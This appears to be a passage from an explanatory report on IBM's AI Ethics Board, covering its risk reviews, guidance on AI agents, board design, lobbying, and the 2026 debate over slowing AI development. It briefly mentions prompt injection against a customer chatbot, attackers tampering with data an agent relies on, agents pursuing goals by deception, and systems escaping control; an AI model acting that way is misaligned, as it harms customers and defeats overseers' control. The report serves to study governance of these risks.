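| Will users enter personal details? | Yes | Personal information in prompt | Delete conversations after 30 days and never train on them |
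| Will customers see answers that no employee has checked? | Yes | Hallucination, incomplete advice | Answer only from the policy documents and link to the clause |
| Can members of the public write to the model? | Yes | Prompt injection | Give the chatbot no access to other customers' files |
| Will people use its output to decide claims? | No | Decision bias | Record why the risk does not apply, and forbid this use in the contract |

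A risk that does not apply is still worth recording, as in the last row. If the insurer later wants claims staff to rely on the chatbot's answers, the record will show which assumption has changed and which risk to reassess. Bagehorn and colleagues also recommend such records so that an organisation can demonstrate how it governs risk.

### Keeping people in charge

Another Board paper, *Augmenting Human Intelligence*, deals with IBM's first principle, that AI should support people's abilities. IBM holds that designers should build in human oversight, agency and accountability for decisions. According to IBM, the paper includes case studies, best practices and performance indicators. The Board later published examples of these indicators in use, and a study of how the AI assistants in IBM's consulting business supplement their users' skills.

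An indicator lets a company check whether it is following a principle. For example, if the insurer's chatbot drafts letters for employees to approve, the insurer could measure how often employees correct the drafts. But a fall in corrections could mean either that the drafts have improved or that employees have stopped reading them.

The Board's next major paper, *AI agents* (2025), addresses this problem of excessive trust. One remedy it suggests is making people think longer before they accept an AI system's recommendation. This uses up some of the time the system was meant to save, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to undo.

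### Guidance on AI agents

The Board's March 2025 paper on agents defines an AI agent as software that uses AI to decide which actions to take towards a goal and can carry them out. A chatbot that hallucinates gives a customer a wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same kind of mistake when it calls another program can pay the wrong person.

The Board traces the risks of AI agents to four features: outsiders can see little of how an agent works, its choice of tools is open-ended, the resulting system is complex, and some of its actions are irreversible. Some of the risks are new, such as an attacker tampering with a website or database that the agent relies on. Others are existing risks that agents make worse, such as a system pursuing its goal by deception or applying what it has learned where it does not fit. Responsibility is also harder to assign because the parts of the system may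 come from different companies.

As a precaution, IBM's consultants give each agent a narrow job and only the tools it needs, and limit it to the permissions of the person using it. If the insurer's chatbot became an agent, an employee who could not approve a £5,000 claim could not get the agent to approve it either. The consultants also track time, computing use and failed attempts to catch an agent that is repeating itself without progress.

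The paper lists 13 risks, five challenges and four effects on society, 22 items in all. The Atlas had the same number of agent entries by July 2025, and the text of one from that May, *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, closely follows the paper. The Board's analysis therefore reached IBM's public catalogue within months. But IBM presents both the agents paper and the earlier one on foundation models as its point of view, and their advice becomes binding on a project team when a reviewer makes it a condition of approval or IBM writes it into its compliance requirements.

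### Chatbots at work and neurotechnology

IBM has published less guidance on how its own employees may use other companies' chatbots. All employees receive AI ethics training every year, but the five-year report describes no rule on outside chatbots. The foundation-model paper identifies risks that such a rule would need to cover. An employee might paste personal, confidential or copyrighted material into a prompt, and the chatbot's supplier might store it or use it to retrain a model. IBM could ban outside chatbots or allow approved ones for material that is already public.

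In 2021 the Board was also discussing brain implants and wearables, which are further from everyday use. Montgomery told Reuters that they could help people with impairments control their movements, but hackers might use them to manipulate thoughts. Reuters did not mention any rule on them. By starting early, the Board can settle its position before anyone at IBM could lose a sale over it, but it has to guess what the products will be able to do.

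## How to judge whether the Board works

The Board publishes its papers but not its decisions on cases, so outsiders have to judge it largely on indirect evidence. They can examine its design, because a committee without information, time or authority is unlikely to achieve much. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five questions to ask about a board: what it is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it has.

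They wrote mainly for companies that build the most advanced AI, and they judge a board by whether it reduces harm to large numbers of people, especially threats to life. They are less interested in lawsuits and damage to reputation, which take up much of the IBM Board's published advice. They do not discuss the IBM Board, but their questions still suit IBM.

### Five questions about design

| Question | Known about IBM's Board | Unknown |
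|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Reviews uses, applies the principles, writes guidance | The text of its charter; any role in approving model releases |
| Legal structure | Internal committee under the Policy Advisory Committee | What would stop executives from dissolving it |
| Membership | About 20 department leaders in 2021, all employees | How members join and leave; length of terms |
| Decision-making | Can approve, attach conditions or refuse | Voting rule; conflicts of interest; power to bind senior management |
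| Resources | Project office, Focal Points, an operations officer, an annual retreat | Budget; members' hours; use of outside experts |

The charter, which the Board's operations officer looks after, would probably fill several of these gaps.

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs that an ethics board could do. IBM's Board clearly does two of them, supporting risk assessments and interpreting the company's principles. It is less clear whether the Board also reviews IBM's risk management as a whole, advises the company's directors, oversees model releases or takes reports from whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a salesperson has misdescribed a project needs to be able to report it to someone other than that salesperson's manager, though IBM may handle such reports outside the Board.

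Management can dissolve an internal board, and its decisions are very hard to make legally binding. IBM's executives granted the Board its "decision-making authority" and could therefore take it back. According to Schuett and colleagues, the only ethics board that could make binding decisions in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, a separate body that rules on content on Facebook and Instagram.

External boards have failed too. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, after protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 because the company had announced Taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. IBM's Board has lasted longer than either, but that doesn't show that it works, because a board that never opposed the company would also last. Its members could also resign in protest,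 though they would be publicly criticising their own employer.

Voting rules can decide a close case. Suppose 12 of 20 members attend a meeting and seven of them want to refuse a profitable contract. If the Board needs a majority of those present, it refuses. If it needs a majority of all members, the seven are four votes short, and the outcome depends on whether the contract can go ahead without a Board decision. Schuett and colleagues also say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. At IBM, that could exclude the head of the department that would earn the revenue.

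Meta's Oversight Board had a budget of $20 million a year. IBM offered the operations officer of its Board between $215,576 and $265,576, so it pays for at least one senior full-time post. The Board is probably limited more by its members' time than by money.

### Independence and secrecy

Rights activists told Reuters in 2021 that internal committees cannot be truly independent and that competition limits what these committees disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said a transparent and independent company committee might be the best solution, but he did not think it was realistic and favoured external oversight.

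IBM, Google and Microsoft replied that they would welcome clear regulation, which they compared to car safety rules, as long as it was flexible enough to keep up with innovation. They also said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. By welcoming regulation, the companies conceded something to their critics, since they were not claiming that their own committees were enough. Their financial argument is weaker, because a board matters most when the responsible choice costs money. Bill Foster, a US congressman, told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for social goals worry about their shareholders and competitors. He concluded that the law should set the same terms for every company.

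IBM could reduce the secrecy without making the Board independent. It has to protect its clients' names, but it could publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them. Axon's board published two annual reports. *The AI ethics trust engine*, an IBM Institute for Business Value study that the Board sponsored, describes how an unnamed financial firm examined all 165 inputs to a credit-scoring model. The firm removed three because it found no causal link between them and a person's ability to repay. IBM could describe its own reviews in this much detail without identifying anyone.

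Another question is whose ethics the Board applies. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *Ethical AI, Possibility or Pipe Dream?*, Montgomery said that during the COVID-19 pandemic IBM was unwilling to build technology to track whether people kept to quarantine. It worked instead on a consortium that pooled supercomputers for drug discovery. Many people would approve, but a government that wanted to enforce quarantine might not. The interviewer pointed out that IBM's own view of ethics prevails in such decisions.

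In the same interview, from about September 2022, Montgomery gave facial recognition as an example of technology that "we simply won't sell". IBM signed the Home Office contract less than a year later. The contract may fit the narrow wording of IBM's 2020 policy, but it is hard to reconcile with her statement. Comparing IBM's promises with public contracts is one of the few tests outsiders can run without the company's help, although it works only for government clients.

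### What the outside case studies can establish

Outsiders have published two case studies of IBM's ethics work, one by the World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center in September 2021 and one by Gartner two years later. Brian Green and Don Heider represented the Markkula Center in the 2021 study. The Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which is partly IBM's own, called the 2021 study "independent".

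That description is generous, because the study is closer to a showcase than an audit. The World Economic Forum published it to encourage other organisations to adopt technology ethics and to promote discussion and evaluation of IBM's methods. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ethics Center, WEF Help Firms Operationalize Ethics in Technology* (2021) refers to a model that the Forum, IBM and the Center created together. IBM also supplied the charts in Green and Lim's summary and takes part in several of the Forum's AI initiatives.

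Green and Lim wrote that ways to measure the successes and failures of companies' approaches might emerge over time. Their summary covers IBM's structure, training and software tools, but does not mention examining the Board's case files. Ganapini praised IBM's approach but thought that companies could be fully trustworthy only alongside independent oversight bodies, clear laws and an informed public.

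Gartner's legal and compliance team produced the other study. IBM has promoted it in two articles, one by Montgomery and Rossi and the other by Reed, a freelance writer. Neither article explains what access Gartner had to the Board's records. Reed's is unreliable on details, since he gives no figures for the benefits he lists and dates the launch of ChatGPT to June 2020, more than two years too early.

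The article by Montgomery and Rossi on IBM's website carries Gartner's standard notice that its research is opinion and should not be read as fact, and that Gartner endorses no vendor. After discussing the study, the article turns to IBM's governance software, which was about to go on sale. Both case studies provide useful evidence of how IBM organised its reviews, but little evidence of whether the reviews led to better decisions.

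### Lobbying and sales

The Board also supports IBM's lobbying. IBM argues for "precision regulation", which would regulate risky uses of AI and not the algorithms themselves. A company that used a language model to screen job applicants would face strict rules, while one that used the same model to write menus would face few. IBM also wants the law to hold both creators and deployers of AI accountable, and it opposes a licensing regime for AI.

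Montgomery presented this position to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, while she was co-chair. Roslyn Docktor, a Board member who works on policy, said the Board "educates lawmakers on AI regulation" and had helped advance "smart public policy".

There are good arguments for precision regulation. It puts the heaviest duties where people are most likely to get hurt, and it spares small developers the cost of a licence. It also suits IBM, which trains its own models and would need a licence under the system it opposes. IBM's interest does not make the position wrong, but lawmakers who hear it from the chair of an ethics board may mistake it for disinterested advice.

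IBM is just as open about the Board's commercial role. It calls its compliance program a "living lab" for its products and presents the AI Risk Atlas as a prime example of how the Board's work feeds into them. Ritika Gunnar, a Board member, manages the product line that includes the governance software, and she recommended the software in her statement in the five-year report. The Board's operations officer also has to help sell the Board's methods.

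Selling governance tools gives IBM a reason to use them properly, because a scandal at IBM would make them harder to sell. It also gives the company a reason to keep embarrassing cases quiet. A Board that published its mistakes would be more useful to the public, and possibly to customers, but it would help IBM's marketing less.

### IBM's argument that ethics pays

IBM responds to worries about mixed motives by saying that acting ethically is usually also profitable. The Board sponsored a three-year project to investigate this claim with the Notre Dame–IBM lab and the IBM Institute for Business Value, the company's business research group. The project included a survey of 915 executives worldwide.

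The researchers sorted companies by the share of their AI budget spent on ethics. In the top quarter, which spent 10% or more, operating profit attributable to AI was on average 30% higher over two years than in the bottom quarter, which spent 5% or less. The 30% is relative, so $10 million of profit from AI at a company in the bottom quarter would correspond to $13 million in the top quarter.

This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since companies that make money from AI can afford to spend more on ethics. Experience with AI could also explain both the profit and the spending. The IBM Institute for Business Value acknowledges that the link most likely reflects how mature a company's use of AI is, and that ethics spending accounts for only a modest part of AI's benefit. Some of the other results depend on executives' own judgments of cause and effect. When asked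 how much customer satisfaction had improved "due to AI ethics", for example, they reported an improvement of 22%.

Even if spending on ethics were proven to pay on average, a particular refusal could still lose money, and the Board has to decide particular cases. In the survey, 62% of executives reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, which suggests that such conflicts are common.

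The survey also found that 53% of executives considered their own organisations' governing bodies for AI ethics ineffective. This is a reason not to treat the existence of a board as evidence that it works, although the figure does not directly measure the effectiveness of IBM's Board. IBM is also ahead of most companies in one respect, because only 26% had adopted anything like its Focal Points and Advocacy Network.

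### Dangerous capabilities

The Board's reviews start from how a model will be used, so they are poorly suited to some risks of powerful models. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous if malicious people get access to it, even if IBM's client wants it only to answer customers' emails. To discover that ability, IBM would have to test what the model can do before releasing it, regardless of its planned use.

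Guardrails in contracts also do little to limit how people use a model that anyone can download, and IBM releases its Granite models openly. IBM argues that "open is safe", partly because outsiders can inspect and improve open technology. Schuett and colleagues discuss two more cautious ways to release a model. A company can keep the model on its own computers, where it can check who is using it and cut off access, or release a smaller version first and watch for misuse. Granite models have mostly been smaller than the leading systems, so the danger is less pressing at IBM than at the companies that build those systems. It would grow if IBM released more capable models or built agents on other companies' models.

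In May 2024 IBM signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, including the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

IBM's report on the Board, published six months later, mentions "voluntary commitments" in general but not the Seoul promises. It also does not say who at IBM decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Board, IBM Research or a separate safety team could make that decision. To judge whether IBM has kept its promise, a reader would need to know its thresholds, the tests it uses to check models against them, and which body can stop a release.

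### Rossi and the debate over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. President Trump replied that a slowdown would help China. The next month, in an interview with Covato (2026), *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, Rossi said that safety and competitiveness are not opposing forces to be balanced, and that companies with trustworthy systems will have the advantage over those with the most powerful models.

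When asked which risks people underestimate today, Rossi named discrimination, the loss of confidence in our ability to establish what is true, and heavy reliance on machines that weakens people's judgment. She added that people debate how many jobs AI will transform far more than how to train people and redesign their roles. A board that reviews how AI is used can address most of these problems. Such reviews are not enough for systems that escape control or enable large-scale cyberattacks, which Rossi said no country wants. She saw room for international agreement on technical standards and testing, even between the United States and China.

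She went further at an event in November, where she said that stopping or slowing a global process is impossible (Pulcini, 2026, *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"*). She objected that proposals to slow down treat developing new capabilities as separate from developing governance, and she wanted to integrate the two.

The case for slowing down is that researchers need time to learn how to test and control new systems. If capabilities advance faster than these methods, companies will release systems they do not understand well. Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Schuett and colleagues cite Google's decision to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A slowdown that bound all the leading companies would let each be careful without falling behind.

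Supporters of a slowdown can also reply to Rossi that it would not have to cover the whole world to gain time, since a small number of companies build the most advanced systems. Petroni (2026), in *L'AI è già dentro le aziende, adesso va governata*, stressed that Amodei's appeal came from inside the industry. Supporters can add that integrating governance into development would itself mean waiting when nobody yet knows how to control a new capability.

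Rossi's side has a strong argument on enforcement. A partial slowdown gains only as much time as the leaders are ahead of those who carry on, and governments would find it hard to verify that everyone had complied. The companies' motives are also open to question, and Galli (2026) asks in *Tra sicurezza e marketing, cosa c’è dietro gli appelli al rallentamento* whether safety or marketing lies behind the appeals for a slowdown. IBM has an interest too, because it sells the governance that Rossi proposes as the alternative. The disagreement is mostly about whether the leading companies and governments could make and verify an agreement, a political question that the Board's experience of reviewing projects does little to answer.

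### Independent measures

The best-known independent score for IBM's AI comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. It rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, such as training data, computing power and the models' effects. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, the highest of any company, while the average was around 40.

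This is better evidence than IBM's own descriptions, because outsiders set the criteria and scored every company against them. It may also reflect well on the Integrated Governance Program, since a company cannot disclose where its data came from without keeping records. But the index does not assess the Board's decisions, and IBM could publish everything about a model and still sell it for a purpose the Board should have refused.

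Figures on the Board's cases would be more informative, but a low refusal rate could mean that Focal Points stop bad proposals early, that sellers have learned not to make them, or that the Board approves almost everything. An outside auditor could help distinguish between these explanations by rechecking a random sample of cases, including some that Focal Points cleared without the Board. It would also help to know how often the Policy Advisory Committee overruled a refusal, and why.
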